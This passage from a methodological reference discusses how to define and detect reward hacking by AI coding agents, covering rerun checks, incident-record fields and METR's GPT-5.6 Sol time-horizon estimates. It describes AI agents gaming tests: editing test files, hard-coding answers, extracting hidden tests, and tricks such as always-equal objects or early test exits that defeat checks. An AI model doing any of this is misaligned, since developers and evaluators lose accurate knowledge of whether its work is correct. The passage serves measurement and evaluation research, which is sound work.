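The main argument for an outcome-based definition is that developers want correct software. An act-based count puts an agent that repairs a bad test in the same category as one that hides a broken program, and most of the 95 edits accompanied correct programs. The choice of definition greatly affects the reported rates. By Gomez's definition, the hacking rate fell from 23.6% without intervention to 5.3% with the policy and reporting tool. If we count all the hard-coding but only the edits known to have let a wrong program pass,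 it fell from about 14.5% to about 2%.

The two definitions also give different labels to failed attempts. If an agent weakens a test but the grader restores it and the broken program fails, the agent has hacked only under the act-based definition. A researcher studying what agents tend to do should count the attempt, but a developer deciding whether to accept the program can ignore it because the program has already failed.

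The two definitions also give different labels when an agent special-cases an input and tells the user. The agent does the same thing as in a concealed hack, but it doesn't pass the result off as correct. Neither definition is right for every purpose, so it is better to record the facts that both depend on.

### A check with two reruns

Two of those facts are whether the program is correct and whether it needed the agent's test edits to pass. The following check is this reference's own construction, not a published method, and it is untested. It applies to a submission that passed all its tests during the episode:

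1. Copy the submitted program into a clean container, restore the original tests and test runner, and run the tests.
2. Run the same program on fresh inputs that the agent has never seen, and compare its outputs with answers from a trusted source.

| Original tests | Fresh inputs | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The program is correct, and the pass didn't depend on any test edit |
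| Pass | Fail | The program special-cases or overfits to the tests, or has a bug they don't cover |
| Fail | Pass | The original tests are defective or out of date, and the agent changed them to accept a correct program |
| Fail | Fail | The program is wrong, and it passed because of a change to the tests or runner |

Gemini's edit of the EvilGenie test script belongs in the first row. The program passed the original script and the held-out tests, so it didn't need the edit to pass. A reviewer who saw only the changed file could easily have assumed the edit was necessary.

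The lookup table for `is_prime` gives the second result, passing the five original tests but failing on new primes. A good-faith attempt that checks only for divisibility by 2 and 3 gives the same result if the new inputs include 25, so a reviewer has to read the program to tell the two apart.

For the third result, suppose the original test for 9 wrongly expects True, and an agent writes a correct function and fixes the test. The function fails the restored test but gives the right answer on every fresh input.

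The function that classifies every odd number as prime gives the fourth result. So does the mixed program from the start of this section, which fails the original test for 20 and classifies 4 and 6 as prime. A reviewer therefore can't tell from the reruns alone whether an agent only edited tests or also stored answers. To identify a mixed case, the reviewer needs to read the program as well as compare the test files.

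### Where the reruns mislead

Defective tests can make both reruns give wrong results. One of EvilGenie's problems requires positive integers, but a held-out test lists "3 0" as the answer when the right answer is −1. In 183 of the 200 episodes Gomez ran on this problem, the recorded result was wrong because a correct program had failed. If these tests supplied the fresh inputs, the check would make correct programs look special-cased.

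When a problem has several valid answers, the trusted source must be a rule that recognises all of them. Gomez had models write such rules from the problem statements, which is feasible for contest problems but much harder for large software projects.

A defective test can also hide a special case, such as the one in Claude Opus 4's integration function, that most fresh inputs would not trigger. Two passes are therefore strong evidence of a correct program only if the fresh inputs include the original test inputs, paired with correct answers.

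A program can defeat the check by returning an object that compares equal to everything or by ending the test process early. The reruns should therefore take plain values from the program and compare them in a separate process.

A program that reads the expected answers while running can also pass both reruns if the reviewer adds the fresh tests to the file it reads. Gabor and colleagues avoided this by putting the held-out cases in a separate file after the agent had finished.

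### Five separate fields

The reruns can't show whether the developer allowed a change or whether the agent told the user about it. A useful incident record would answer five questions separately. Here are the answers for three cases that an act-based label would all call "reward hacking":

| Field | Gemini's edit in EvilGenie | Claude Opus 4's integration function | Gemini 3.1 Pro's harmful edits under Gomez's written policy |
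|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent change? | Test script, including its time limit | Program, with a special case for one test | Test files |
| Did the developer allow it? | No rule reported | No rule reported | No |
| Did it produce the pass? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is the program correct? | Yes | Not for one formula and range | No |
| Did the agent disclose it? | Not reported | Yes | No |

Only the edits by Gemini 3.1 Pro are clearly hacks under both definitions. Fixing Gemini's edit in EvilGenie takes little more than restoring the script. For the integration function, the user has to decide what to do about the incorrect test, and the agent's note already shows where to look.

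In a mixed episode, the reviewer should fill in the fields separately for each change, except for correctness, which is judged for the whole program. The mixed `is_prime` needed both of its changes to pass, because it fails the test for 20 when that test is restored and fails the tests for 1 and 9 when the stored answers are removed.

Keeping correctness separate from the agent's conduct also prevents confusion. Gomez's verdict of "solved" took both into account. The second model checked the disputed results and found 14 episodes in which the output was correct but the judge had ruled "not solved" because it considered the agent's behaviour suspicious. A reader interested in programming ability would want a different answer for those episodes than one interested in honesty.

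The disclosure field should cover only what the agent told the user or another responsible person. Across Gomez's five conditions, agents raised a concern about the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 797 of 1,800 episodes, but they raised one in the submitted answer in only 213. The record should also include what the agent disclosed, because an agent can complain about a test without admitting that it changed the test.

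Reviewers also need to be able to enter "unknown", which is more informative than a confident label based on a guess. Most of the incidents in the previous section would have at least one unknown field.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating can change a model's measured ability dramatically. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and calculated the horizon in three ways:

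| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, although all three are based on the same model behaviour. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left several informative long tasks without any data. As The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports, only five of METR's 228 tasks are designed to take 16 hours or more, so the labels on a few attempts can change the estimate a great deal.

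METR defines cheating as improving the result by exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using strategies that the task disallows. Gemini's unnecessary edit in EvilGenie wouldn't count under this definition because it didn't improve the result, but it does count under Gomez's.

In one of METR's examples, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. The label "cheating" fits both, but it doesn't specify whether the model then wrote a program that works in general or one that only returns what the model found.

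The five fields would settle part of this. If the attempt would have passed without the cheat, METR could reasonably count it as a success. If it passed only because of the cheat, it can't show whether the model would have solved the task honestly, however it is labelled. METR relied on other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, to conclude that the model was not far ahead of others.

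### Is "reward hacking" enough?

A single yes-or-no label may be enough for a developer who has to accept or reject a program, or a trainer who has to give or withhold a reward. Simple labels are also easier to get right. On the sound problems in EvilGenie, GPT-5 made one error when it sorted two agents' submissions into reward hacks, heuristics and legitimate attempts. Asking a judge for five answers gives it more chances to be wrong, and some combinations of answers are so rare that researchers would have few examples to check.

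But a yes-or-no answer depends on a definition, and readers can't tell from the term "reward hacking" which one the researcher used. Developers also can't tell from it whether to protect the tests or look for special cases in the program.

A researcher can work out a single label from the five fields under either definition, but can't recover the fields from the label. It therefore makes sense to use the label to find suspicious episodes and fill in the fields only for those. This needn't take much work when hacking is rare. Gabor and colleagues had to review by hand only 27 of the 462 submissions from their three commercial agents.
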